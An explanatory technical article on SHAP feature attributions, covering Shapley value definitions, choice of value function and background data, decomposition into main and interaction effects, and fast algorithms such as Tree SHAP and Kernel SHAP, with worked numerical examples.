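# Combining Local Explanations into a Global Picture of a Model: Beeswarm Plots, Dependence Plots and Interaction Values

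## Per-sample attributions and the table they form

A feature attribution is a number that measures how far one input, or feature, moved one of a machine-learning model's predictions away from a reference output. Researchers compute attributions because the most accurate models for large datasets are often too complicated for even experts to interpret directly. The attributions for every feature of every sample in a dataset form a table, and averages and plots made from that table have become a common way to describe a whole model. The usual kind of attribution is the SHAP value. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) calls SHAP by far the most widely used explanation method in science.

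A model here is a function with adjustable parameters, and training adjusts them until the function's outputs come close to known answers. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a neural network that predicts whether a patient in critical care will die. Each patient is one sample. The patient's age and pre-existing conditions are features, the individual values that go into the function. After training, a hospital can run the function on a patient whose outcome nobody knows yet.

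An explanation of such a model can be global or local. A global method gives age one score for the whole model. A local method gives age a separate score for each patient, so age might raise the predicted risk of an 85-year-old and lower that of a 25-year-old. Some global scores are computed without explaining individual predictions. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles one feature's values among the samples and measures how much the model's error grows. Summaries of attributions instead combine thousands of local explanations. The table of attributions preserves differences between individuals, which can be lost when the scores are averaged.

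### Dividing the credit for one prediction

Local explanation is difficult because features don't act separately in most models. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, illustrate the problem with a small decision tree for disease risk. Its output is 80 for a person with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average output is 20, which leaves 60 points to explain for a person with both symptoms. If we learn about the fever first, the average output rises from 20 to 40, so we attribute 20 points to the fever and the other 40 to the cough. If we learn about the cough first, the shares swap.

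Shapley values, a method from 1950s game theory for dividing a team's winnings, settle this by averaging over the orders, which gives each symptom 30 points. Lundberg and his co-authors also asked 34 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and an even split was the most popular answer. This result is little support for any broader claim, because the two symptoms play identical roles in the tree and almost any rule of fairness would divide the points evenly.

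To apply the idea to a real model, one needs a rule for the model's expected output when only some features are known. This rule is the value function. Write v(S) for its result when S is the set of known features. With nothing known, v gives the average prediction, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call the base value. With everything known, v gives the prediction itself. The SHAP value of feature i (the name stands for SHapley Additive exPlanation) is then

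φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The second bracket is the change in expected output when feature i joins the features already known. The first bracket is a weight, and it comes from counting orders. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features revealed before i and (M − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those revealed after it, out of M! orders in total. So the formula is the same average over orders as in the fever example, with identical steps collected together. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, which makes direct calculation hopeless for large models, though a shortcut named Tree SHAP gives exact answers for models built from decision trees.

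A model with two features is small enough to work through by hand:

f = x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2

Let x1 and x2 be independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The model's output is 4 at (1, 1), −2 at (1, −1), −2 at (−1, 1) and 0 at (−1, −1), so the average prediction is 0.

For the sample (1, −1), the model predicts −2. With neither feature known, v is 0. If only x1 = 1 is known, x2 could be either value, so v is the average of 4 and −2, which is 1. If only x2 = −1 is known, v is the average of −2 and 0, which is −1. With both known, v is −2. The two features can be revealed in either order.

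| Order | Change credited to feature 1 | Change credited to feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 1 − 0 = 1 | −2 − 1 = −3 |
| x2, then x1 | −2 − (−1) = −1 | −1 − 0 = −1 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 0 | −2 |

The two attributions add up to −2, the prediction minus the average prediction. Attributions always add up to this difference, because in every order the steps go from the average prediction to the actual one. Their sum is therefore the same in every order, and averaging over the orders doesn't change it. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy.

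They also proved that, among methods that write a prediction as a constant plus one number per feature, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy and two further conditions, missingness and consistency. Missingness requires that a feature absent from the input gets an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are already known.

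The fever tree shows that a seemingly sensible attribution method can violate consistency. Lundberg and colleagues alter the tree by adding 10 points to the output whenever the person has a cough. For a person with both symptoms, the cough's SHAP value rises from 30 to 35, and the fever's stays at 30. An older heuristic by Ando Saabas credits features only in the order in which the tree splits on them. The original tree splits on fever first, which leaves 40 points for the cough. The altered tree splits on cough first, so the cough's credit falls to 25 points even though the model now depends on it more.

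### What it means for a feature to be unknown

The uniqueness theorem holds only for a fixed value function and doesn't determine which one to use, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) compare several choices and find that they give very different attributions, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". That verdict is a little strong, because for any one value function the theorem still rules out single-order methods such as Saabas's. But two analysts who choose different value functions can report different SHAP values for the same prediction.

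Most models cannot run with features missing, so the missing values have to be replaced. There are two main ways to draw the replacements. In what follows, x_S denotes the known values in the sample and X denotes a random draw from the data.

- Interventional SHAP draws the unknown features independently of the known ones: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ], where X_rest holds the drawn values of the features outside S.
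- Observational SHAP draws the unknown features from their distribution given the known ones: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

The methods agree in the two-feature example because x1 and x2 are independent. Real features rarely are. Suppose a model predicts income from age and years of work experience, and the sample is a 20-year-old. Interventional SHAP will combine the age of 20 with the experience of other people in the data, and so will evaluate the model on, for example, a 20-year-old with 35 years of work experience. No such person exists, so the training data contained none and the model's output is an extrapolation. Interventional SHAP still includes that output in its average.

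Observational SHAP avoids impossible people, but it can credit a feature that the model never uses if that feature is correlated with one the model does use. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives an example of a linear model in which a feature with a coefficient of zero gets as large an attribution as the feature it is correlated with.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the observational value function, then suggested assuming that features are independent to simplify the computation, so the name has covered both versions from the beginning. Bhattacharjee and colleagues explain that the interventional version is more common in practice because drawing from a conditional distribution is hard. This requires a good model of how every group of features depends on every other.

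The values that fill in for unknown features come from a set of samples called the background data. Interventional SHAP keeps the known features of the sample being explained, copies the unknown ones from a background sample and runs the model. It repeats this for each background sample and averages the outputs. The background data therefore fix the reference point of every attribution. In a linear model with independent features, for example, the attribution of a feature with weight w is w times the difference between the feature's value and its average in the background data. For a person of average height, the attribution for height is therefore zero, whatever its weight in the model.

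The effect can be large even in the two-feature example. For the sample (1, 1), the prediction is 4 and the attributions are 2 and 2. Suppose we replace the background data with samples that all have x2 = 1, half of them with x1 = 1 and half with x1 = −1. The average prediction over this background is 1. Revealing x2 does not change the expected output, because every background sample already has x2 = 1. Revealing x1 raises the expected output from 1 to 4, whether it is revealed first or second. The attributions therefore become 3 and 0, although the model, the sample and the prediction are unchanged.

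Some methods use a single reference sample, or baseline, as the background, so the choice of sample matters even more. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* warns against the common baseline in which every feature is zero, because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. For example, a person with a height and weight of zero is not a helpful comparison.

### The attribution table

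Repeating the calculation for the other three samples with the original background gives the attribution table for the two-feature model. The samples and their predictions are on the left.

| Sample (x1, x2) | Prediction | Attribution of feature 1 | Attribution of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| (−1, 1) | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a local explanation, and its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, which is 0 here. Each column holds one feature's attributions for every sample in the dataset. All the entries are in the unit of the model's output, whatever the units of the features. For example, attributions for age and blood pressure might both be changes in the log odds of death, so one can compare or add them without converting between years and millimetres of mercury.

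Every summary of the model starts from these columns and rows. The mean absolute attribution averages the absolute values in a column to give one number per feature (with the signs kept, both columns above would average to zero). A beeswarm plot draws each column as a horizontal band of dots, one per sample, placed by attribution and coloured by the feature's value. A dependence plot shows a column against the feature's values. For feature 1, it would have two dots at x1 = 1, at heights 2 and 0, and two at x1 = −1, at heights 0 and −2. SHAP interaction values split each entry into the feature's own effect and half of each of its interactions with other features. Clustering compares rows and groups samples whose predictions have similar explanations.

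### Where the approach came from

Shapley values were used in machine learning before SHAP. An early version, Shapley regression values, required retraining the model on every subset of the features. Later methods avoided this by filling in withheld features from the training data, much as interventional SHAP does. In their May 2017 paper on explaining single predictions, Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including three based on Shapley values and the popular local explainer LIME, all use the same kind of sum. They argued for Shapley values because no other explanation of this form meets their three conditions.

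Within weeks, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, had computed SHAP values for a whole dataset of 518 participants in an Alzheimer's study and clustered the participants by their rows of SHAP values. The 2018 paper by Lundberg, Erion and Lee added the SHAP summary plot (the beeswarm), the dependence plot and interaction values. It tried out the plots on a model of mortality fitted to 9,932 people from an American health survey. Plots with a dot for every person were practical because Tree SHAP had cut the time needed to explain each prediction to a fraction of a second.

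Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, developed the plots into a general programme that used local explanations as "building blocks for global understanding". *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in January 2020 as *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*. The tables were large by then. The paper's mortality dataset, for example, has 14,407 people and 79 features, which gives more than 1.1 million attributions.

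One of the paper's demonstrations shows why it can be useful to keep SHAP values for every sample. The team simulated the deployment of a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take, and swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through the data. The model's overall error did not reveal the swap. The team also computed SHAP values for the model's error instead of its prediction, and a plot of the room 6 feature's values over time clearly showed when the swap happened. A planted fault is an easy test, but the same kind of plot for another feature, general anaesthesia, led them to a temporary problem in the hospital's electronic records that nobody had noticed before.

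The 2019 paper argues for building global explanations from local ones because an explanation of a single sample can be more faithful to the model than a description that has to fit all samples at once. For individual rows, the uniqueness theorem supports this argument, given a value function. The theorem does not extend to the average of a column, but researchers were still using such averages to decide which features to discard. In 2025, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote that this practice had no guarantee and set out to provide one.

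## How one attribution mixes a feature's own effect with its interactions

In the attribution table for the two-feature model f = x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, feature 1 has an attribution of 0 for the sample (1, −1). The model does respond to x1 there, because changing x1 to −1 would raise the prediction from −2 to 0. The attribution is zero because it adds together two effects that happen to cancel. A functional decomposition separates them. It writes the model as a constant plus one term for each feature, each pair of features and each larger group:

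f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

The single-feature terms are the main effects, and the terms for two or more features are the interaction effects. A model with M features has 2^M terms, including the constant, though many can be zero.

### Where the terms come from

There are many ways to write a model in this form. The running example is x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, which equals 4 + 3(x1 − 1) + 3(x2 − 1) + 2(x1 − 1)(x2 − 1). The main effect of x1 has a slope of 1 in the first version and 3 in the second.

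A value function settles the choice. The constant is v(∅), the expected output when no feature is known. The main effect of feature 1 is v({1}) − v(∅). The interaction of features 1 and 2 is whatever remains of v({1, 2}) after subtracting the constant and both main effects, which comes to v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅). The last sign is a plus because subtracting both v({1}) and v({2}) removes the constant twice. The same bookkeeping, known as inclusion-exclusion, gives the term for any group S:

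f_S(x_S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(L)

where the sum runs over every set L contained in S, including the empty set and S itself.

In the running example, where the features are independent, v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = x1 and v({2}) = x2, so the formula returns 0, x1, x2 and 2·x1·x2. The rival version comes from the same formula with the single sample (1, 1) as the background data. A main effect therefore depends on both the model and the background data.

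Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved that the formula gives a valid decomposition if v(S) depends only on the values of the features in S and v equals the prediction when every feature is known. Both interventional and observational SHAP meet these conditions. Conversely, if v(S) is defined as the sum of all the terms in a decomposition that involve only features in S, the formula returns those same terms, so choosing a value function is equivalent to choosing a decomposition.

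*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2023) gives a condition that determines the terms for interventional SHAP. When one averages the model over any group of features, drawing their values independently of the rest, the terms that contain at least one of those features must add up to zero, leaving only the terms that contain none of them. Only one decomposition satisfies this condition for every group. With that decomposition, one can average a feature such as gender out of a model by deleting every term that contains it.

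### Each term divides equally among its features

The SHAP value of a feature is the sum of all the terms that contain it, each divided by the number of features in the term:

φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + …

Since v(S) is the sum of the terms inside S, a term such as f₁₂₃ enters the expected output only when the last of its three features becomes known, so in any one order the whole term goes to that feature. Over all orders, each of the three features comes last equally often, so each receives a third of the term. The same argument works for a term of any size, and it accounts for all the factorials in the original SHAP formula.

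In the running example, the attribution of feature 1 is x1 + x1·x2, where x1 is its main effect and x1·x2 is half of its interaction with feature 2. This matches the column in the attribution table.

| Sample (x1, x2) | Main effect of feature 1 | Half of the interaction | Attribution of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

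In both zeros, the feature's main effect cancels its half of the interaction, but the signs of the two terms are reversed from one zero to the other. Hiabu and colleagues use the same model to warn about such zeros. Their features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3. For the sample (1, −0.7), the main effect of feature 1 is 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4. They explain the zero by the interplay of correlations and interactions, but the features in the table above are independent, so an interaction can produce a zero without any correlation.

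### What the sum leaves out

The problem is clearest in a model with no main effects. Let f = x1·x2, with the same independent features. If we know only one feature, the expected output is that feature times the average of the other, which is 0. Both main effects are therefore zero, and the interaction is the entire model. Each feature still gets an attribution of x1·x2/2. For the sample (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and each attribution is ½.

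The model g = (x1 + x2)/2 has no interaction, but for the sample (1, 1) it has the same prediction as f, 1, and the same attributions, ½ and ½. Yet changing x1 to −1 lowers the output of g to 0 and the output of f to −1. Someone who has only this row of the attribution table cannot tell which model produced it. Bordt and von Luxburg state more generally that one cannot tell from individual SHAP values whether a prediction comes from main effects or from complicated interactions. More rows can help, since for the sample (1, −1) the attributions are −½ and −½ under f but ½ and −½ under g.

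Whether x1·x2 has main effects depends on the background. If x2 equals 1 in three quarters of the background samples, its average is ½, and feature 1 has a main effect of x1/2. Because x2 is mostly positive, a larger x1 raises the output on average.

The identity also shows that a SHAP value is not a slope, though it is often read as one. Each term depends on the sample's own values and on averages over the background, with no special weight on the model's behaviour near the sample. Suppose a model uses age only to add 10 points of risk from the age of 65. At 80 the slope is zero, since a slightly older patient has the same risk, but the attribution for age is still positive if the background includes people under 65.

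Attributions avoid this mixing only in models without interactions. Statisticians call such models generalized additive models because they add up one curve per feature. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that interventional SHAP recovers each curve exactly, up to a constant, however strongly the features depend on one another. To test this, they trained such a model on American census data about travel to work and estimated its SHAP values with Kernel SHAP, which works for any model. For the feature they plotted, the estimates lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

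Other kinds of model can be far from additive. In the same paper, a random forest that predicts income and classifiers that label a sample by its nearest neighbours both relied on interactions among many features at once. The nearest-neighbour classifiers tended to be less accurate than the additive models, so heavy interaction is not a sign of a better model, though it makes each attribution harder to read.

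### Why analysts rarely report every term

One could avoid the mixing by reporting the terms themselves, but with 20 features there are a million of them. Models built from small decision trees have fewer terms, because a tree cannot create an interaction between features it doesn't use. Hiabu and colleagues give the example of a model with two trees, one that splits on features 1 and 2 and another that splits on features 3, 4 and 5. Treating the trees separately requires 10 averages, compared with 31 for treating the model as one function of five features. The researchers provide software that does this for XGBoost, a popular method for building models out of many trees.

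Estimating the terms is a separate problem, because each is calculated by adding and subtracting averages that all carry sampling error. Bordt and von Luxburg tested estimation on checkerboards of several dimensions, where the output is 0 or 1 depending on the colour of the square. A seven-dimensional checkerboard has only a seven-way interaction, so each feature's attribution is a seventh of that term. With too few samples, their estimates contained lower-order effects that did not exist. These disappeared for the three-dimensional board as the number of samples increased. For seven dimensions, the method reliably detected the interaction but could not measure it precisely with any reasonable number of samples.

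A compromise is to report terms for groups of up to n features and divide the larger terms among the reported ones. Bordt and von Luxburg define a family of such attributions, called n-Shapley values. SHAP values are the case n = 1, SHAP interaction values are the case n = 2, and the full decomposition is the case where n equals the number of features.

### How the identity reached machine learning

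The identity is older than SHAP. Game theorists call the terms Harsanyi dividends, after a 1963 paper by John Harsanyi. Bordt and von Luxburg trace the equal division of the terms to a 1997 theorem by Grabisch. In 2014 the statistician Art Owen divided the variance of a model's output among its features in the same way. Thomas Keevers derived the identity again in a 2020 technical report.

Three groups then applied it to SHAP in August and September 2022. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2022) works through the case of three features and shows that the weights of ⅓ and ⅙ in the SHAP formula give a feature its whole main effect, half of each of its pair terms and a third of the three-way term. Hiabu and colleagues identified the decomposition behind interventional SHAP, and Bordt and von Luxburg covered every value function that meets their two conditions. *Unifying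 Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two traditions as a common basis for feature-based explanations.

Herren and Hahn had called the terms a functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which needed correction. Functional ANOVA goes back to a 1948 paper by Wassily Hoeffding, and it requires more than that the terms add up to the model. For independent features, each term must average to zero over any one of its features. The terms are then orthogonal, meaning that the average product of any two is zero, and their variances add up to the variance of the model. In the running example, the variances of x1, x2 and 2·x1·x2 are 1, 1 and 4, and the variance of the output is 6. In an August 2026 revision, Herren and colleagues explain that the earlier versions had blurred two claims. The division into Harsanyi dividends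 always holds, but one can read the dividends as functional ANOVA terms only when the features are independent.

### Dependent features and competing decompositions

When features are dependent, different value functions give different terms. Bordt and von Luxburg give a minimal example, f = x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 are normal variables with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Interventional SHAP returns the terms x1 and x2. Observational SHAP returns main effects of (1 + ρ)x1 and (1 + ρ)x2, because knowing one feature gives information about the other. The sum of these main effects differs from the prediction by ρ(x1 + x2), so the formula adds an interaction of −ρ(x1 + x2), even though the model only adds its two inputs.

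A third option is the generalized functional ANOVA, which Charles Stone developed in 1994 and Giles Hooker later named. It requires each interaction to be orthogonal to every function of a smaller group of its own features, so the interaction contains nothing that those smaller groups could explain. It doesn't require full orthogonality, so two main effects may still be correlated with each other.

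The running example shows how the three differ. Suppose x1 and x2 each still take the values +1 and −1 equally often, but now agree in three quarters of the samples, so their correlation is 0.5. The average prediction, and therefore the constant, rises from 0 to 1. Feature 2's main effect always has the same form as feature 1's.

| Decomposition | Main effect of feature 1 | Interaction | Attribution of feature 1 at (1, −1) |
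|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | x1 − 1 | 2·x1·x2 + 1 | −0.5 |
| Observational | 1.5·x1 | 2·x1·x2 − 1 − 0.5(x1 + x2) | 0 |
| Generalized functional ANOVA | x1 | 2·x1·x2 − 1 | −0.5 |

All three add up to the same model. The first and third also give the same attributions here, though they don't in general. Only the third has an interaction term that contains nothing x1 or x2 could explain alone. Even in the third, the variances of the terms no longer sum to the variance of the model. They are 1, 1 and 3, which total 1 less than the model's variance because the two main effects are correlated.

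When features are correlated, using conditional averages can greatly change their attributions. Herren and colleagues computed SHAP values for the model −2·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 0.5·x3 at the sample (1, 1, 1). With independent features, the attributions were −2, 1.5 and 0.5. With strongly correlated features and conditional averages, they were −0.39, −0.03 and 0.41.

### Explicit formulas for the generalized decomposition

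Hooker defined the generalized functional ANOVA as the solution to an optimization problem with many constraints, which made it hard to compute. A group of researchers in France has since found explicit formulas for three kinds of input. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) gives the first result, for features with two possible values. Each term in the decomposition is a pattern of plus and minus signs, divided by the probability of the term's feature values and multiplied by a coefficient.

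The third row of the table above follows this rule. The interaction 2·x1·x2 − 1 equals 1 when the features agree and −3 when they disagree. Each agreeing combination has a probability of 3/8 and each disagreeing one a probability of 1/8, so the interaction averages to zero for any fixed value of x1 or x2 and leaves nothing for a main effect to explain.

With the patterns fixed, finding the coefficients is an ordinary least-squares problem. It still has 2^M unknowns, so the researchers kept only main effects and, for some datasets, pairwise interactions. On six datasets, these terms accounted for 66% to 100% of the variance in the tested models' outputs.

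Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, extended the formula to features with any number of categories. They also proved that it gives a single answer only when every combination of categories has a positive probability. If two features are always equal, for example, one can write the model in terms of either, and the data give no basis for choosing between them. Real datasets rarely meet this condition. A well-known mushroom dataset has 8,124 samples and about 10^14 possible combinations. The researchers therefore add simple terms first and skip any that earlier terms already determine, so the answer depends on the order in which they consider the features.

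For a mushroom classifier, main effects alone reproduced the output almost perfectly, in 0.3 seconds. For a neural network that classifies poker hands, they explained only 0.3% of the variance. The poker task is close to f = x1·x2, since a single card gives very little information about whether a hand contains a pair or a flush. The paper remarks that main effects and pairwise interactions are often sufficient, but this depends heavily on the task.

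Dividing these terms equally among their features gives another kind of SHAP value for dependent features. When the features are independent, it should match the usual kind. The team checked this on two datasets whose features are independent because every combination of categories is equally common. The match was looser than the team suggests. On the first dataset, which rates cars, the largest mean squared difference from Kernel SHAP was 0.029, or a typical difference of about 0.17, which is large if the outputs are probabilities. Kernel SHAP used only 200 background samples, so sampling error may explain the difference.

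Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, extend the method to continuous features by replacing the patterns of signs with polynomials and again dividing by the probability density. They prove that every model whose output has a finite variance has exactly one expansion of this kind, and that small changes in the model cause only small changes in the coefficients. The proof assumes that each feature has a bounded range and that the density stays above some positive minimum for every combination of values within those ranges. Age and years of work experience break this second assumption, because some combinations of the two are impossible.

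In experiments with four types of model and six datasets, main effects and pairwise interactions together reproduced at least 85% of the variance in the models' outputs. These figures are averages over whole datasets, so an interaction can still dominate the explanation of an individual sample. The researchers call their estimator a proof of concept and do not yet have a theory of how large its errors are when it learns the density from data.

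## Computing attributions for every sample in a dataset

Beeswarm plots and mean absolute attributions require attributions for every sample in a dataset, but computing them directly from the SHAP formula is far too slow. The mortality dataset has 79 features, so there are 2^79, or about 6 × 10^23, sets of known features. At a billion sets per second, explaining the prediction for one of the dataset's 14,407 people would take 19 million years.

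Before 2018, analysts could estimate SHAP values from a random sample of feature sets. This was often practical for one prediction, but the estimates were noisy and each one required running the model many times. Tree SHAP avoided both problems for models built from decision trees.

### How Tree SHAP works

A decision tree sends a sample from the root to a leaf, which holds the output. Each split on the way compares one feature with a threshold. Models such as XGBoost add up the outputs of many trees. The SHAP values of a sum of models are the sums of the individual models' SHAP values, so Tree SHAP can handle each tree separately and add the results.

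The algorithm first finds the tree's expected output when some features are unknown. It follows the sample's branch at each split on a known feature. When a split uses an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training samples that took it, using counts the tree already stores.

The fever tree splits on fever, then on cough, and outputs 80 only for people with both symptoms. If we know only that a person has a cough, the expected output is 40. Half of the training samples had a fever, so the fever branch, where a person with a cough gets an output of 80, receives half of the weight. The other half goes to the branch without fever, where the output is 0.

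Let T be the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in any tree, M the number of features and D the largest depth of any tree (the number of splits between the root and the furthest leaf). Repeating this calculation for every set of known features takes O(TL2^M) time, so the number of steps grows in proportion to T × L × 2^M.

Tree SHAP gets the same result by processing all the sets at once, leaf by leaf. For a given set, a leaf's weight in the expected output is a product with one factor for each feature on the path to that leaf. A known feature has a factor of 1 if the sample's value leads towards the leaf and 0 if it leads away. An unknown feature's factor is the share of training samples that took the branch towards the leaf. Features not on the path don't affect the weight, so at most D features matter for that leaf.

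Because the weights in the SHAP formula depend only on the size of a set, the algorithm can add together the products for all sets of the same size. A path with ten features has 1,024 sets but only 11 sizes, from 0 to 10. The algorithm updates the total for each size whenever it reaches a new feature on its way down the tree. If a feature appears twice on a path, the algorithm removes the earlier entry before updating the totals.

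At the leaf, the algorithm takes one feature out of the totals and combines the rest using the SHAP weights. It multiplies the result by the leaf's output and by the difference between the feature's known and unknown factors. In the fever tree, a person with both symptoms reaches the leaf with an output of 80, where each symptom has a factor of 1 when known and ½ when unknown. Taking out the fever leaves only the cough, with a total of ½ for size 0 and 1 for size 1. The two sizes have equal weight, so the average is ¾. The fever's attribution is 80 × (1 − ½) × ¾ = 30, as before. The other leaves add nothing because their output is 0.

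Adding or removing a feature takes at most about D steps, one for each subset size. The algorithm removes up to D features at each leaf, so it takes up to about D² steps per leaf and O(TLD²) time for the whole model. With 100 features and a depth of 10, the factor D² is 100, and it replaces a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

In the 2018 paper, Lundberg and colleagues report that explaining one prediction of an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds. At that speed, explaining 10,000 samples would take about 13 minutes. They later compared the algorithm with the direct calculation on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features, to confirm that both give the same values.

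### Training counts or background samples

The algorithm above is the path-based version of Tree SHAP. It is exact for its own value function, which is neither the interventional nor the observational one. At each split, it uses the proportion of training samples reaching that split that went down each branch. These proportions depend on the features higher up in the tree, but not on what we know about features lower down. As a result, two trees that compute the same function can produce different attributions.

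Suppose that fever and cough each still occur in half of all people, but now three quarters of people have either both symptoms or neither. The average prediction rises to 30. If the tree splits on fever first, learning that a person has a fever raises the expected output to 60, because three quarters of people with a fever also have a cough. Learning only that the person has a cough raises it to 40, because the algorithm still uses a probability of one half for fever. The attributions for a person with both symptoms are as follows.

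| Method | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Path-based, tree splits on fever first | 35 | 15 |
| Path-based, tree splits on cough first | 15 | 35 |
| Interventional SHAP | 25 | 25 |
| Observational SHAP | 25 | 25 |

Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) acknowledge this inconsistency in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* but explain that the path-based version is the most widely used because it is fast. Its attributions match those of interventional SHAP when features are independent, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that the two differ when features are correlated.

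In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues added a version of TreeSHAP that computes interventional SHAP values exactly for a given set of background samples. It compares the explained sample with one background sample at a time. At each split, the algorithm follows a single branch if both samples would take it. Otherwise it follows both, treating the feature as known on the explained sample's branch and unknown on the other. At each leaf, it computes the SHAP weight from two counts: how many features on the path separated the two samples, and for how many of those the path followed the explained sample's branch. Explaining one prediction takes O(TRL) time, where T is the number of trees, R the number of background samples and L the maximum number of leaves per tree. Explaining a whole dataset requires processing every pair of explained and background samples, which can be very slow.

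### Faster algorithms

Later algorithms avoid the pairing. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) compares run times on a dataset of computer network connections, with about 3 million samples to explain and 4.9 million background samples. The model has 100 trees of depth 6. Some methods ran on a graphics processor (GPU), which performs many simple calculations at once.

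| Algorithm | Year | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| Tree SHAP with background samples | 2020 | 8 years (estimate) |
| GPUTreeSHAP | 2022 | 3 months on a GPU (estimate) |
| PLTreeSHAP | 2023 | 44 minutes |
| WOODELF | 2025 | 162 seconds, or 16 seconds on a GPU |

Nadel and Wettenstein's WOODELF algorithm uses the fact that a leaf's contribution depends only on which splits on its path each sample passes. A path with six splits has 64 possible patterns. The algorithm counts how many background samples have each pattern, calculates each combination of patterns once, and looks up the result for every explained sample. The amount of computation grows with the number of explained samples plus the number of background samples, instead of their product.

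Deep trees are a problem for this method because the number of combinations triples with each extra split, reaching 14 million at depth 15. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF-HD*, found a regularity in the combinations that reduces this growth from a tripling to a doubling. They tested the new method on a fraud dataset with 118,108 samples to explain and 472,432 background samples. For 100 trees of depth 12, the run time fell from 58 minutes to 104 seconds. At depth 21, the new method took 3 hours, or 12 minutes on a GPU. WOODELF and PLTreeSHAP ran out of memory at depth 18.

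The path-based version has also become faster with Quadrature-TreeSHAP, which replaces the totals for each size with a different average. If each of the other features is known with probability p, averaging a feature's effect over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives its SHAP value. In the fever example, the cough's expected factor is (1 + p)/2, which averages to the same ¾. Eight fixed values of p are enough to make the calculation as accurate as the computer's standard number format allows, so the work at each leaf hardly depends on depth.

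In its developers' tests on 12 XGBoost models, the new method was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as Tree SHAP on an ordinary processor, with a median of 3.84. The smallest gain was on a model for which Tree SHAP already explained 1,000 predictions in 3 milliseconds. On a GPU, the new method was 1.84 to 6.95 times as fast as GPUTreeSHAP. It was also more accurate for trees deeper than 32 levels, remaining stable where rounding errors stopped Tree SHAP's attributions from adding up properly. XGBoost's developers have merged the version for ordinary processors into the library.

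### Kernel SHAP for other models

A neural network has no leaves to work through, so it needs another method. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, needs only the model's outputs. It draws random sets of known features and uses background samples to estimate v(S) for each set S. It then fits an additive formula to the results:

v(S) ≈ β₀ + Σ βᵢ

where the sum runs over the features in S. The fit is a weighted linear regression, and the formula must match v exactly when no features are known and when all of them are. Every other set has the weight

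(M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With ten features, a set with one or nine known features has 70 times the weight of a set with five. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with every set included, the coefficients β₁, β₂ and so on are exactly the SHAP values.

In the running example x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, the sample (1, −1) has v = 1 when only x1 is known and v = −1 when only x2 is known. The two coefficients must add up to the prediction of −2, and the two sets have equal weight, so the best fit has coefficients of 0 and −2. These match the SHAP values in the attribution table. Each coefficient is 1 below the value of v it is fitted to, because an additive formula cannot reproduce the interaction.

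These misses also cause Kernel SHAP's noise. If a model has no interactions, the formula fits every set perfectly, so it doesn't matter which sets the method draws as long as there are enough to determine the coefficients. If there are interactions, the best fit depends on which sets the method draws, and even a feature that the model ignores can get a nonzero attribution by chance.

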